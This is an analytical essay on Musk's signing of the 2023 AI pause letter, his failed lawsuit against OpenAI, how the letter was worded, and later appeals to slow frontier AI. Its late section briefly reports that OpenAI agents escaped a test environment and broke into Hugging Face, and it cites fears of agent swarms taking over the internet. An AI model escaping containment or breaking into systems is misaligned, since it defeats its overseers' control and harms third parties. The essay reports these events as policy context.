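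The letter came up in court on 30 April, according to The Verge's *An “ongoing conversation” around open source*. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" and that hundreds of other people had signed it. The Verge's report reverses the order of xAI's founding and the letter, but it is a journalist's running summary from court, so the mistake may not be Savitt's. His question makes more sense with the correct order, in which xAI already existed when Musk signed.

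Musk's answer does not address the question. Whether the letter was binding has no bearing on whether its readers should have known about xAI, and very few of the other signatories had just founded competitors to OpenAI. His answer fits his claim that he never expected a pause, but it fits less well with his wish to be on record, because someone who signed for that reason would normally be proud of having signed. However, he was under hostile questioning and had an obvious reason to make the letter sound unimportant.

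Savitt also pressed Musk more generally on his reputation as a defender of safety. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* said that hours of questioning implied Musk's concerns seemed to sharpen "whenever someone else had the wheel". Musk testified that he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI, and Savitt asked whether anyone else had ever claimed that the meeting was about that. Musk also argued that AI would be safe only in the hands of people not trying to make money from it, then acknowledged that xAI was for-profit. When Savitt asked whether the profit motive endangered safety there too, Musk agreed that it was an issue across the board.

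Sarah Eddy, another of OpenAI's lawyers, used the same contradiction in her closing argument. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, she told the jury that if Musk had really believed advanced AI had to come from an open-source non-profit, he would have founded xAI as one. This is a good argument against his lawsuit but a weaker one against his signature on the letter, because FLI had not asked anybody to become a non-profit.

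*Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that before the jury came in, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told Musk's lawyers that their client was building a company in "the exact same space" despite the dangers. When his lawyer Steven Molo insisted that extinction was a real risk, she replied, "I believe that you believe that", and called it ironic that Musk was developing the same technology (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She made these remarks during an argument about which testimony to allow and was not ruling on Musk's sincerity.

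The judge allowed very little testimony about the dangers FLI had warned of. Musk's lawyers had hired Stuart Russell, whom FLI had consulted on the letter, as an expert witness at $5,000 an hour. She let him speak about discrimination, lost jobs and the race between companies, but not about catastrophe or extinction. She told the lawyers that the trial was not about AI safety.

On 18 May the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They deliberated for about 90 minutes, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). He had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The jurors concluded that he had known about the conduct he complained of as early as 2021. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it at once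 and dismissed his claims.

Savitt told reporters that the finding confirmed that the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The finding doesn't support Savitt's claim, because the jurors decided when Musk knew enough to sue, not why he sued. Jurors who thought he was honest and jurors who thought he was a jealous competitor could both have found that he waited too long.

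The verdict does even less to settle why Musk signed the letter. A ruling on the merits would have decided only whether OpenAI's leaders broke their promises to him, and they could have broken those promises whether he signed out of fear or ambition.

### Three explanations compared

Musk may have signed because he wanted to delay OpenAI. He may have feared AI and wanted everyone to stop, while preparing to compete if they did not. Or he may have wanted the credit for having warned people. Each explanation leads one to expect somewhat different behaviour:

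| | Delay | Fear, with a plan to compete | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | He hides xAI for as long as a pause seems possible | He has little reason to hide xAI beyond ordinary business caution | He hides xAI if it would spoil the gesture |
| Hiring | He hires quickly whether or not the others stop | He hires in case they carry on, and would halt if they halted | He hires as if there were no letter |
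| Earlier warnings | He mostly warns about competitors who are ahead of him | He warns for years and accepts limits on his own companies | He warns often and in public |
| Later conduct | He finds other ways to slow OpenAI, and resists limits on xAI | He builds with unusual care and supports limits on xAI | He reminds people of his warnings and does little else |

The hiring is the least informative of these. All three explanations predict that Musk would recruit researchers in the spring of 2023, and they differ only over what he would have done if the other laboratories had stopped, which they never did. His recruiting after the launch doesn't help distinguish them either. Altman testified to "a lot of efforts to recruit our employees" once Musk had announced xAI (Lopatto, 2026), but by July a pause was plainly not going to happen.

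Musk's silence about xAI in late March somewhat supports the view that his motive was delay or credit. If he feared AI but meant to compete, he could have said openly that he wanted everyone to stop, including himself, but would not leave the field to OpenAI. That would even have made the letter more persuasive, since a developer who offers to stop is harder to accuse of trying to catch up. But he discussed his plans on television in April, while FLI was still campaigning for the pause. If he had been relying on secrecy to win a delay, he would probably have declined to discuss them, even after newspapers had found the filing.

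Musk's earlier warnings are the best evidence that he didn't sign the letter only to delay competitors. In 2014 he compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", and the next year he gave FLI the $10 million. In July 2017, while still co-chairman of OpenAI's board, he told a meeting of American state governors that AI endangered civilisation and that they should regulate it early. Such rules would have applied to OpenAI and Tesla too, which counts against Savitt's suggestion that Musk worried only when someone else was in charge. A cynic can reply that Google was ahead of both companies in 2017.

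Musk also worried about the race in his private messages from those years. In a 2016 email to colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, he wrote that DeepMind was "moving very fast" and that he feared OpenAI was "not on a path to catch up". He thought making OpenAI a non-profit might have been a mistake, because people there felt less urgency. So he was warning the public about AI while pushing his own laboratory to go faster, as he did again in March 2023. The second explanation predicts this pattern, but the pattern also fits a simpler wish to be in control, which is how Sutskever saw the 2017 negotiations. According to OpenAI's counterclaims, Sutskever wrote to Musk then that "absolute control is extremely important to you".

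Musk's later conduct is mixed. He tried other ways of holding OpenAI back. In November 2024 he asked the court for an emergency order to block its restructuring, which the judge refused the following March. In February 2025 he and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for its assets, an offer OpenAI calls a sham. Meanwhile, according to OpenAI, xAI built what was thought to be the world's largest supercomputer in three months, with 100,000 chips. But if Musk believed he was wronged in 2019, he had a reason to go to court unrelated to delaying OpenAI.

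Musk also said in August 2024 that California should probably pass its bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, even though it would have applied to xAI. Governor Newsom later vetoed the bill, but unlike the letter it had a real chance of taking effect. Someone who cared only about slowing OpenAI had little reason to support it. In September 2026 Musk also endorsed an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in favour of slowing down. But endorsements are easy to make, and xAI has fought a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms.

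xAI's own products are harder to square with fear of AI as a strong motive. Axios noted Grok's tendency to post racist messages and create sexual images of people without their consent. These are different dangers from loss of control, and a person can lie awake over extinction and be careless about insults. Yet a developer who believed that the technology might kill everyone would presumably want to show that he could control a chatbot.

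The wish for credit explains a good deal of Musk's behavior with few assumptions. It fits his November 2023 statement, his silence about xAI, his lack of any visible effort to bring about the pause, and the way he recalled his warnings in court. It does not explain the $10 million or the California bill very well, because a man who wanted only applause could have won it without either.

Fear and a wish for credit together therefore explain more of the record than a wish for delay does, though the two are hard to separate and Musk could have had both. He may also have wanted delay, since he had a grievance against OpenAI and risked nothing by signing, but that is unlikely to have been his only reason. Messages from March 2023 in which he told Birchall or an investor why he was signing would be better evidence than anything he has said since. He could also have provided better evidence at the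 time by promising to stop xAI's hiring and chip purchases for as long as the other laboratories stopped training.

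## Which features of the letter invited suspicion

Musk's signature would have raised doubts about any appeal to OpenAI to stop. But some of FLI's own choices about how to word the letter and how to collect and publish signatures also made the accusations easier to make.

### The threshold

FLI set the limit at "more powerful than GPT-4", a model OpenAI had released eight days before the letter's date. That phrase did more than any other in the letter to encourage the charge that the pause was meant to let rivals catch up, because it asked everyone to stop at the leader's latest model. The choice also had an honest purpose. GPT-4 was the strongest system the public knew about, and readers with no technical knowledge could understand the request at once.

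The word "powerful" caused more trouble than the name GPT-4. A laboratory has to decide whether to train a model before anyone can test it, so it could not have known whether the model would be more powerful than GPT-4, or at which tasks. The Future of Life Institute added to the confusion in its FAQs of 31 March, which first described the pause as covering models "larger" than GPT-4 and further down suggested a limit on training computation. A company can train a smaller model for longer, on more text, and end up with a better one, which would break the letter's limit on power but not a limit on size. Outsiders could not have applied a limit on size because OpenAI kept GPT-4's size secret.

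Computation was the best of the three measures, because a company knows before it starts roughly how many chips it will run and for how long. The letter already referred to computation. It quoted an OpenAI statement that was partly about limiting "the rate of growth of compute", and its proposals for governments included tracking large pools of computing power. FLI could have set the threshold as an amount of computation. OpenAI would still have reached it first, but the request would not have named OpenAI's product.

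The Future of Life Institute (FLI) came closer to this in *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a fourteen-page paper for governments that it published on 12 April and revised a week later. The paper includes an estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch that OpenAI used about eight times as much computation to train GPT-4 as Google used for Minerva, the next closest model. FLI proposed that governments should make companies complete a risk assessment before they get large amounts of computing power, and that chips should alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. But it still gave no number for the pause, and it left future national agencies to choose a threshold for regulation. Cottier's estimate also helped the critics, because if OpenAI was that far ahead, its known competitors could have used several times as much computation as before without reaching the limit.

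### The length of the pause

FLI asked for a pause of "at least 6 months" and gave no condition for ending it. Readers who suspected that the pause was meant to help competitors catch up could imagine it lasting until they had. Those who suspected a publicity stunt could say that six months was too short to write safety rules for a poorly understood technology. FLI probably chose a short period because companies might agree to it. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, Zvi valued the pause almost entirely as practice in cooperation, for which six months would be enough.

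The letter does come close to setting a condition for ending the pause. FLI wanted shared protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but it described them as work for the pause and did not say that the pause should last until they were ready. In a footnote, FLI claimed "ample legal precedent" for this standard, but its example, the OECD's AI principles, sets a much lower one, that systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". A car with good brakes meets the OECD's standard, though nobody could prove beyond reasonable doubt that it is safe.

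The Future of Life Institute (FLI) changed the request in its April paper, where it wrote that it had called for a pause "until they have protocols in place". A pause on those terms has no expiry date. FLI admitted that governments might not carry out all its recommendations within six months, but thought a pause "would hold the moving target still" in the meantime. In September, it published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). FLI was probably just using the date to get attention for regulation, but the headline fits a fixed six-month pause better than the open-ended one it had described in April.

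One more sentence in the letter would have been enough to set a condition for further development. Zvi would have allowed development only "once we are certain that the new system can be contained", and release only with public risk assessments. FLI included such a condition in its 2025 statement on superintelligence, which calls for a ban until there is broad scientific agreement that development will be safe and strong public support for it.

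### The four questions

FLI asked four questions beginning "Should we", the first about propaganda and the last about risking "loss of control of our civilization". These questions fed the charges of hype and distraction. A question lets a writer describe a frightening future without claiming that it is likely or saying when it might come, so critics have nothing to check. Nobody wants to lose control of civilisation, so a reader can agree with FLI's answer without seeing any evidence that the danger exists.

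Arvind Narayanan called the letter's questions "nonsense" and "ridiculous", according to Vice. He accepted that the long-term concerns were valid, but said on Twitter that they had been "repeatedly strategically deployed to divert attention from present harms". This was a claim about motive, though he did not say whose strategy he meant. Supporters of caution were uneasy too. Zvi would have preferred FLI to ask openly for a full halt, if it wanted one, rather than make developers prove that a new system would be good for society.

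The mixture did help FLI find signatories. James Koppel, who worried most about existential risk, told Struckman and Kupiec that FLI wanted enough "common ground" to attract as many supporters as it could. People could sign whether they feared for jobs or feared extinction. Even the FLI founders who defended the letter emphasized different things. Zvi noted that Jaan Tallinn explained it on the BBC as a matter of existential risk, while Max Tegmark played down the part about jobs. But the broad appeal also let hostile readers treat whichever question they found silliest as the letter's real subject.

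FLI could have made statements instead and said how sure it was of each, as it did for the most part in its April paper. It began with misinformation and discrimination, which it said AI systems were already causing. It then turned to lost jobs and weapons, which more advanced systems could bring about, and kept the end of human existence for "the most harrowing scenarios". A footnote gives the kind of probability that the letter lacked. In a 2022 survey of over 700 AI experts, nearly half gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect on humanity. FLI also wanted governments to keep records of incidents such as the arrest of an innocent person after a facial recognition error. But the paper offered nothing for the underpaid content moderators or the artists, so it answered only part of the distraction charge.

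### Borrowed claims and the "AI summer"

FLI cited only Microsoft and OpenAI for its claim that AI systems were becoming human-competitive, which gave the critics their best evidence of hype. It may have thought that developers could hardly dispute their own papers. A company's admission that its product is harmful is credible because the company loses by making it, but the company's praise for its product is much weaker evidence. FLI relied on admissions when it cited interviews in which the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind discussed the dangers of AI, but on self-praise when it cited papers about how capable GPT-4 was. It could have added OpenAI's own warning that GPT-4 did worse than people in many real situations.

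The FAQs did not fix this. In answer to whether the letter fuelled hype, the Future of Life Institute wrote that AI systems were "already human-competitive at a very wide variety of tasks", a stronger claim than the letter's, and cited no source. It acknowledged that it might be wrong about how soon machines would match the best humans at almost everything. It answered readers who still thought this was hype better, with two examples of harm from existing systems that did not require anything like general intelligence. Researchers had shown that a model for designing medicines could design biochemical weapons instead, and a person had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

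At the end of the letter, FLI promised an "AI summer" in which people would "reap the rewards" of the systems they already had. It probably wanted to show that it was not against technology and that a pause would be painless. But a promise of rewards from existing products sounds like advertising, and it suggests that those products need little attention. According to Vice, Timnit Gebru found it ironic that FLI wanted to stop work on models more powerful than GPT-4 but failed to address the many concerns about GPT-4 itself. Zvi supported the letter, but he thought if GPT-4 was dangerous, the danger would come from combining it with plugins, which the letter did not address.

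FLI could have asked for outside audits of GPT-4 during the same six months. In April it recommended that general-purpose systems pass an independent audit before release and that their developers be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless. It also noted that plugins for ordering food or booking travel increased the range of possible harm. These recommendations covered future products fairly well, but a pre-release audit rule would have come too late for GPT-4.

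### False names and the early release

FLI's open signature form displayed names that nobody had checked. An open form lets an organisation show that its support goes beyond experts and famous people, but FLI could have opened it later and first published only the signatures of the hundreds of people it had approached itself. But the form was already open when the text leaked, and pranksters found it.

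Yann LeCun and Xi Jinping became the best-known false signatories, but Sam Altman's name was more misleading because it made him appear to be asking his own company to stop. His name appeared again after the embargo ended, although FLI had by then told Pirate Wires that it had tightened its vetting. The rapper Ja Rule's name seems to have reached the top of the list. Several people who worked in AI told Pirate Wires that some of the names shocked them and that they "didn't trust any of it".

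FLI stopped displaying new names "due to high demand", according to its notice, which didn't mention the false ones. In the notice, FLI claimed only to have directly verified the signatures near the top. Vice reported that FLI had given a broader assurance that it had verified all signatories "through direct communication", which is hard to believe because the list had just included the president of China. FLI was more open in its FAQs about the names that had been "incorrectly and maliciously added". PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that FLI had introduced a check on each new signatory. FLI now calls a signature on its letters "verified" only if it has been in contact with the person or can link to a public declaration.

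The false signatures, such as Xi Jinping's, have no bearing on any of the three main charges, since they aren't evidence of why Yoshua Bengio signed or how powerful GPT-4 was. But readers who have just learned that some of the names are fake will naturally be less impressed by the rest.

### Headlines about Musk

Time published Perrigo's story online at 12:01 a.m. New York time on 29 March, which suggests that FLI had set its embargo to end at midnight. The headline names one signatory, Elon Musk. Over the next few days, Reuters wrote of a "Musk-backed campaign", and The Star's *Elon Musk’s AI letter is a ‘hot mess’ of hype, say critics* (2023) made the letter sound like his work, although FLI staff had written it.

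FLI could easily have predicted these headlines, though it did not choose them. Editors would rather put Musk in a headline than a professor of computer science. His name got FLI the attention it wanted, but it also encouraged readers to judge the letter by his interests. As Struckman and Kupiec complained, almost nobody took notice of most of the other signatories. FLI could have published the letter first under the names of Bengio and Stuart Russell, whom it had consulted, and added Musk's a week later. The letter would probably have received less coverage but a fairer hearing.

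### What signing cost

Signatories gave FLI their names and committed to nothing else. Game theorists call this cheap talk. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises the theory: talk that requires no sacrifice and binds nobody can be informative when speaker and listener have similar enough interests, but it can also be mere babble. You believe a friend who says he is waiting at the north entrance of the station, because he gains nothing by misleading you, but you ask to see the papers when a man selling a car says it has never been in an accident.

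Suppose FLI writes to a hundred executives, of whom fifty want safer AI and fifty only want to slow down a competitor. Signing is free, so forty of the first group sign and thirty-five of the second. Someone who sees a signature can then put the chance that it is sincere at 40 out of 75, or 53%, hardly more than the 50% he would have guessed without it. Now suppose that every signatory must also freeze his own company's chip purchases during the pause. Perhaps twenty-five of the sincere executives still sign, but only two of the others. The chance of sincerity rises to 25 out of 27, or 93%. In general:

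odds of sincerity after signing = odds before × (share of sincere people who sign ÷ share of insincere people who sign)

A signature is better evidence of sincerity if signing has a drawback that puts off insincere people more than sincere ones. Signing FLI's letter had no such drawback, and some people signed very casually. One anonymous signatory told Struckman and Kupiec that they "didn't read it all". Emad Mostaque of Stability AI signed and then tweeted, as Vice reported, that he didn't think "a six month pause is the best idea".

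The signatures of professors were still worth something. Most had no competitor to slow down, so they were more like the friend at the station. DeepMind's researchers even risked annoying their employer. The doubt applies mainly to people with an AI company of their own, and they could have removed much of it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described four kinds of costly signal in October 2023. Each suggests something that such a signatory might have offered:

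| Kind of signal | How it costs the sender | What a signatory with an AI company could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Breaking a public promise is embarrassing | Promise to train nothing stronger than the company's current best model during the pause |
| Sunk costs | The sender pays at the start | Pay for an outside testing laboratory before anyone else agrees to stop |
| Installment costs | The sender keeps paying later | Let inspectors check how the company uses its chips for six months |
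| Reducible costs | The sender pays at the start but may earn some of it back | Move engineers to making models easier to understand, which may also improve the products |

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is about governments, adds a stronger option, in which the sender makes its promise difficult or impossible to break. A company, for example, could have leased its chips to universities for the length of the pause. But promises about AI are hard to check, so *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests also looking at what organisations reveal in their ordinary business.

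*Measuring the Machine* (2026), which discusses several appeals from 2023 together, records a complaint that leading signatories were executives who could have paused AI development themselves. This hardly fits FLI's letter, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it. The executives who did sign were not known to be working on any system more powerful than GPT-4, so they were asking other people to make the sacrifice, which is a different reason for suspicion.

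FLI also published no statement of the signatories' interests. Medical journals expect authors to declare payments from drug companies, and FLI could have put a similar short note beside each name. Readers would then have learned that Musk had given FLI money and, if he had been willing to disclose it, that he had just founded an AI company. In the FAQs, FLI mentions neither Musk nor anyone's business interests. In its April paper, FLI recommends that AI systems tell users about conflicts of interest, for example when a chatbot prefers a certain brand because its developer profits. Yet on the second page it quotes Mostaque on putting "commercial priorities to the side" and gives his job without mentioning that his company competed with OpenAI.

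### Terms that should have reassured readers

Some of FLI's requests don't fit the cynical readings. A competitor who hoped to overtake OpenAI by breaking the pause would not want it to be "public and verifiable", or to include "all key actors", since he would become one if he caught up. Someone who wanted to help companies sell AI would be unlikely to ask for liability, which makes every sale riskier, or for outside auditors, who might find faults. Liability also applies to harm that is happening now, which counts against the charge that the letter was a distraction from present harms.

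These terms did not reassure many critics, partly because FLI gave little detail. It did not name the key actors or explain how anyone would verify a pause, and it covered the measures for governments in one long sentence near the end. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, thought that the people behind the letter had "intended it, probably, as a conversation starter", according to Fortune. Google was one of the few companies that would have had to pause, but he evidently did not read the letter as an offer to accept or refuse.

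Calling for regulation can also look self-interested, because a large company can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than a small one. *Measuring the Machine* mentions critics who accused signatories of trying to "moat out" their competitors, and Computing reported that some opponents thought the letter favoured the companies already in front, "inadvertently or otherwise". This is nearly the opposite of the charge that companies behind the leader wanted to hold it back so they could catch up. Both effects are possible, but no single signatory could easily have wanted both, and the leading companies had not asked for the letter.

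FLI's April paper made these terms more convincing. It proposed that someone harmed by an AI product could in some cases recover the full damages from either the developer or the business that used it. Mostaque's company and Musk's could have faced such claims, as could OpenAI. This was the closest FLI's campaign came to imposing a cost on its own supporters, though they would have paid it only if lawmakers had acted.

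### Evidence and appearances

A feature of the letter is evidence for a charge only if it would have been less likely had the charge been false. FLI based its claims about capability on developers' papers. This is evidence of hype, because a writer who was careful not to exaggerate would have looked for independent evidence or used weaker words. The letter contains no demand about GPT-4 itself, which is evidence that the pause, its main request, neglected present harms.

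The threshold supports the catch-up charge as a claim about the pause's effects, because it would have stopped the leader first whatever anyone intended. It is weak evidence of motive, since a cautious author would probably have drawn the line in the same place. The vagueness of the request is slight evidence against a plan to stall OpenAI, because anyone with such a plan would have wanted a limit that OpenAI could not dispute and a condition that kept the pause going. Vague wording is more typical of a group that wants many different people to sign quickly.

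An undisclosed interest is evidence only about the signatory who has it. An honest competitor had good reason to mention his company, so Musk's silence counts somewhat against him, but not against the professors who also signed. The fact that signing required no sacrifice is even weaker evidence, because sincere people also sign petitions that require none.

The false names, the early release and the headlines would have been about equally likely whether or not the letter was honest. They were also what readers were most likely to see in the first few days, before looking at any footnotes.

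## Whether later appeals drew the same charges

After the pause letter, people worried about AI published several more appeals. Four of them left out two features that critics of FLI's letter had complained about, a limit set at a competitor's product and a pause of fixed length. They therefore provide a rough test of which features provoked suspicion. If those two led critics to charge that signatories wanted time to catch up, the four later appeals should have drawn that charge less often.

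### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023, two months after newspapers reported the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence appeal, the *Statement on AI Risk*. The *Statement* called for making the prevention of human extinction from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", but did not ask anyone to stop anything.

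This time the heads of the leading laboratories signed. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement posted the same day, lists Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. It also lists executives from Microsoft and Google, but none from Meta. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. FLI had not taken this precaution when it opened its form.

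Nobody could plausibly accuse these signatories of wanting to catch up with OpenAI, because OpenAI's chief executive was one of them and the statement would not have delayed him. The charge of hype was a better fit than before. Kapoor and Narayanan had accused FLI of making the companies' products look more powerful than they were, and now the companies' own leaders were suggesting that their technology might end humanity. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

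Calls for regulation soon drew the same suspicion. In October 2023 Yann LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture, which means getting rules written to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving away the weights of its models and had its own reasons to dislike new rules.

In the press release, Hendrycks tried to head off the distraction charge by mentioning "immediate AI risks like malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment" and saying that governments and the industry also needed to confront the risk of extinction. But most people read only the one-sentence statement, and extinction is the only AI risk it mentions.

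### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing AI that greatly outperforms people at almost all mental work. The ban would stay until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". These conditions replaced the six months of the 2023 letter and made it clearer when the restriction would end, but the statement didn't specify how many scientists make a consensus. FLI's polling on public support found 64% in agreement and 5% in favour of the status quo, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

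FLI again relied on the companies, this time as evidence of their aims, writing that many of them had the stated goal of building superintelligence in the coming decade. A company is a fairly good authority on what it is trying to build, even if it is a poor one on how good its product is. A critic who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could still object that asking for a ban makes the idea respectable.

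Futurism's *Steves Unite* called the signatories a "staggeringly idiosyncratic array" of religious, media and technology figures. Steve Wozniak signed again, and Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, the former adviser to Donald Trump, also signed. The page has shown 71,390 signatures, more than twice as many as the 2023 letter. The heads of the leading laboratories did not sign.

Very few of these people could have made money from a ban. A duke, for example, had no obvious commercial reason to want OpenAI delayed. If anyone accused them of wanting to catch up, the accusation got little attention. That same month David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made a cynical charge about AI warnings, but against a company. He said Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw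 Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which strongly favours Sacks.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

More than 1,100 employees of AI developers published the next appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July 2026. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but leaves open whether anyone should use those tools to slow down.

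A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Altman told a podcast that it was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", according to ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026). He did not sign the statement, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did, as did Amodei and the chief scientist of Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies.

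The signatures were unevenly spread. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who searched the list for company names and took the number of employees from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

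Anthropic's staff were therefore about five times as likely to sign as Google's. Musk had that month called Anthropic "obviously currently the leader in AI", according to the Financial Express' *‘I was wrong about Anthropic’, Elon Musk hails Claude Fable*. A cynic might infer that people at the leading company wanted to freeze the race while they were ahead, but Anthropic has always recruited people who worry about AI, which would produce the same figures. Mowshowitz found Musk's AI company "conspicuously missing", though a developer behind the leaders should have been well represented if wanting to catch up had been the main reason to sign.

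The signatories said they turned to the government because each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would be better off if both held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the other does. That is a reason to want an outside party to enforce a slowdown, even without wanting to harm a rival.

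Some people still dismissed the statement as "motivated by profits or delusion", in Mowshowitz's summary. Altman seems to have expected the charge, since he said the industry would have to slow down in a way that didn't "feel like regulatory capture for anyone" or like collusion. A suspicious reader might also notice that Anthropic had recently declined to sign a letter in favour of open-weight models, which compete with its own. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who follows AI closely, pointed this out, along with Anthropic's separate published position, in which the company warned of the models' misuse but said it had never advocated a ban on them.

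Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, made a complaint similar to one about the 2023 letter. He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models breaking out of test environments, while many signatories meant human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but thought the ambiguity was right because it let more people sign.

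### Amodei's essay

On 12 September 2026, Amodei went further on his own in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. He argued this because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the whole internet. He proposed that outside evaluators should work inside each company with an employee's access, that companies in democratic countries should agree on limits, and that governments should then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He immediately committed Anthropic to the first of these proposals.

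Amodei thought a pause had "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time, and studying the models of the time for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like doing psychology on bacteria. That is a fair point against six months of safety research on GPT-4, but it doesn't count against Mowshowitz's view of the pause as practice in cooperation.

Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes, did not mention any particular policy. As when he signed the 2023 letter, he owned a company that stood to gain if the leader slowed down. This time, however, the company was public knowledge, and the leader itself had asked for the slowdown. Musk also had an interest in Anthropic's success, because it had agreed in May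 to rent a whole data centre from him for roughly $1.25 billion a month until 2029.

The critics targeted Amodei instead. Sacks, by now chair of the President's council of science advisers, told him and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, saying their two companies were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. In the full post, which appears in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told them to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". He said they feared lawsuits if their products enabled a serious cyberattack, and that customers wanted reliable models anyway. If they did not slow down voluntarily, he wrote, everyone would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

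Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who had complained in 2023 about the attention paid to existential risk, now called the plan "a cartel by any other name", according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Vice-President JD Vance told an audience that companies begging for regulation seemed to him "a bit of a Trojan horse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that only rich, established companies could bear the burden of new rules. It also objected to METR, which Amodei had suggested as an evaluator. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine reports that some of its funding comes from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Amodei's sister. Amodei should have told readers about that connection. The connection also matters to the charge of hype, because METR's measurements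 are some of the best evidence that AI has improved as fast as the companies say.

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was less hostile. He agreed that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but he did not trust the AI industry to restrain itself. In a shorter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf added that Amodei was very concerned but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". He also thought the proposals failed in their details. Amodei had compared the outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf objected that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

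Gabriela Ramos, in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, suspected nearly the opposite of what Sacks did. She thought Amodei might be offering voluntary measures to pre-empt regulation as pressure for laws grew. A company could want some rules and fear others, but its main aim in making a proposal can't be both to bring about regulation and to prevent it.

### Six weeks of delay

Several critics had said that talking about slowing down required no sacrifice. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* complained in September that no company had named a model that the plan would delay.

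In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had put off the main stage of training its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its security was not good enough by then. The company had also moved dozens of engineers to safety work, with more than 100 other employees to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). His essay is the only one of the four appeals whose author is known to have given up something substantial. Google had released four new models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so a competitor was using the time. The releases also count against Sacks's claim that two companies could slow frontier AI development by themselves.

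The sacrifice was limited. Smaller experiments continued, which would recover part of the lost time, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic had also raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to investors eleven days before he announced the delay in the essay.

The cynics were not impressed. David Strom, in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), told readers that however cynical they were, "you are not cynical enough", and repeated a joke retitling the first essay "We Must Regulate My Competition". Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, called the plan "Skynet with a press office". Six weeks without training should have made Amodei somewhat more believable under the reasoning about costly signals, since a company that cared only about its lead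 would be less willing to risk it. But Strom objected mainly to the laws Amodei wanted, and a short delay could benefit the company if it helped to pass them.

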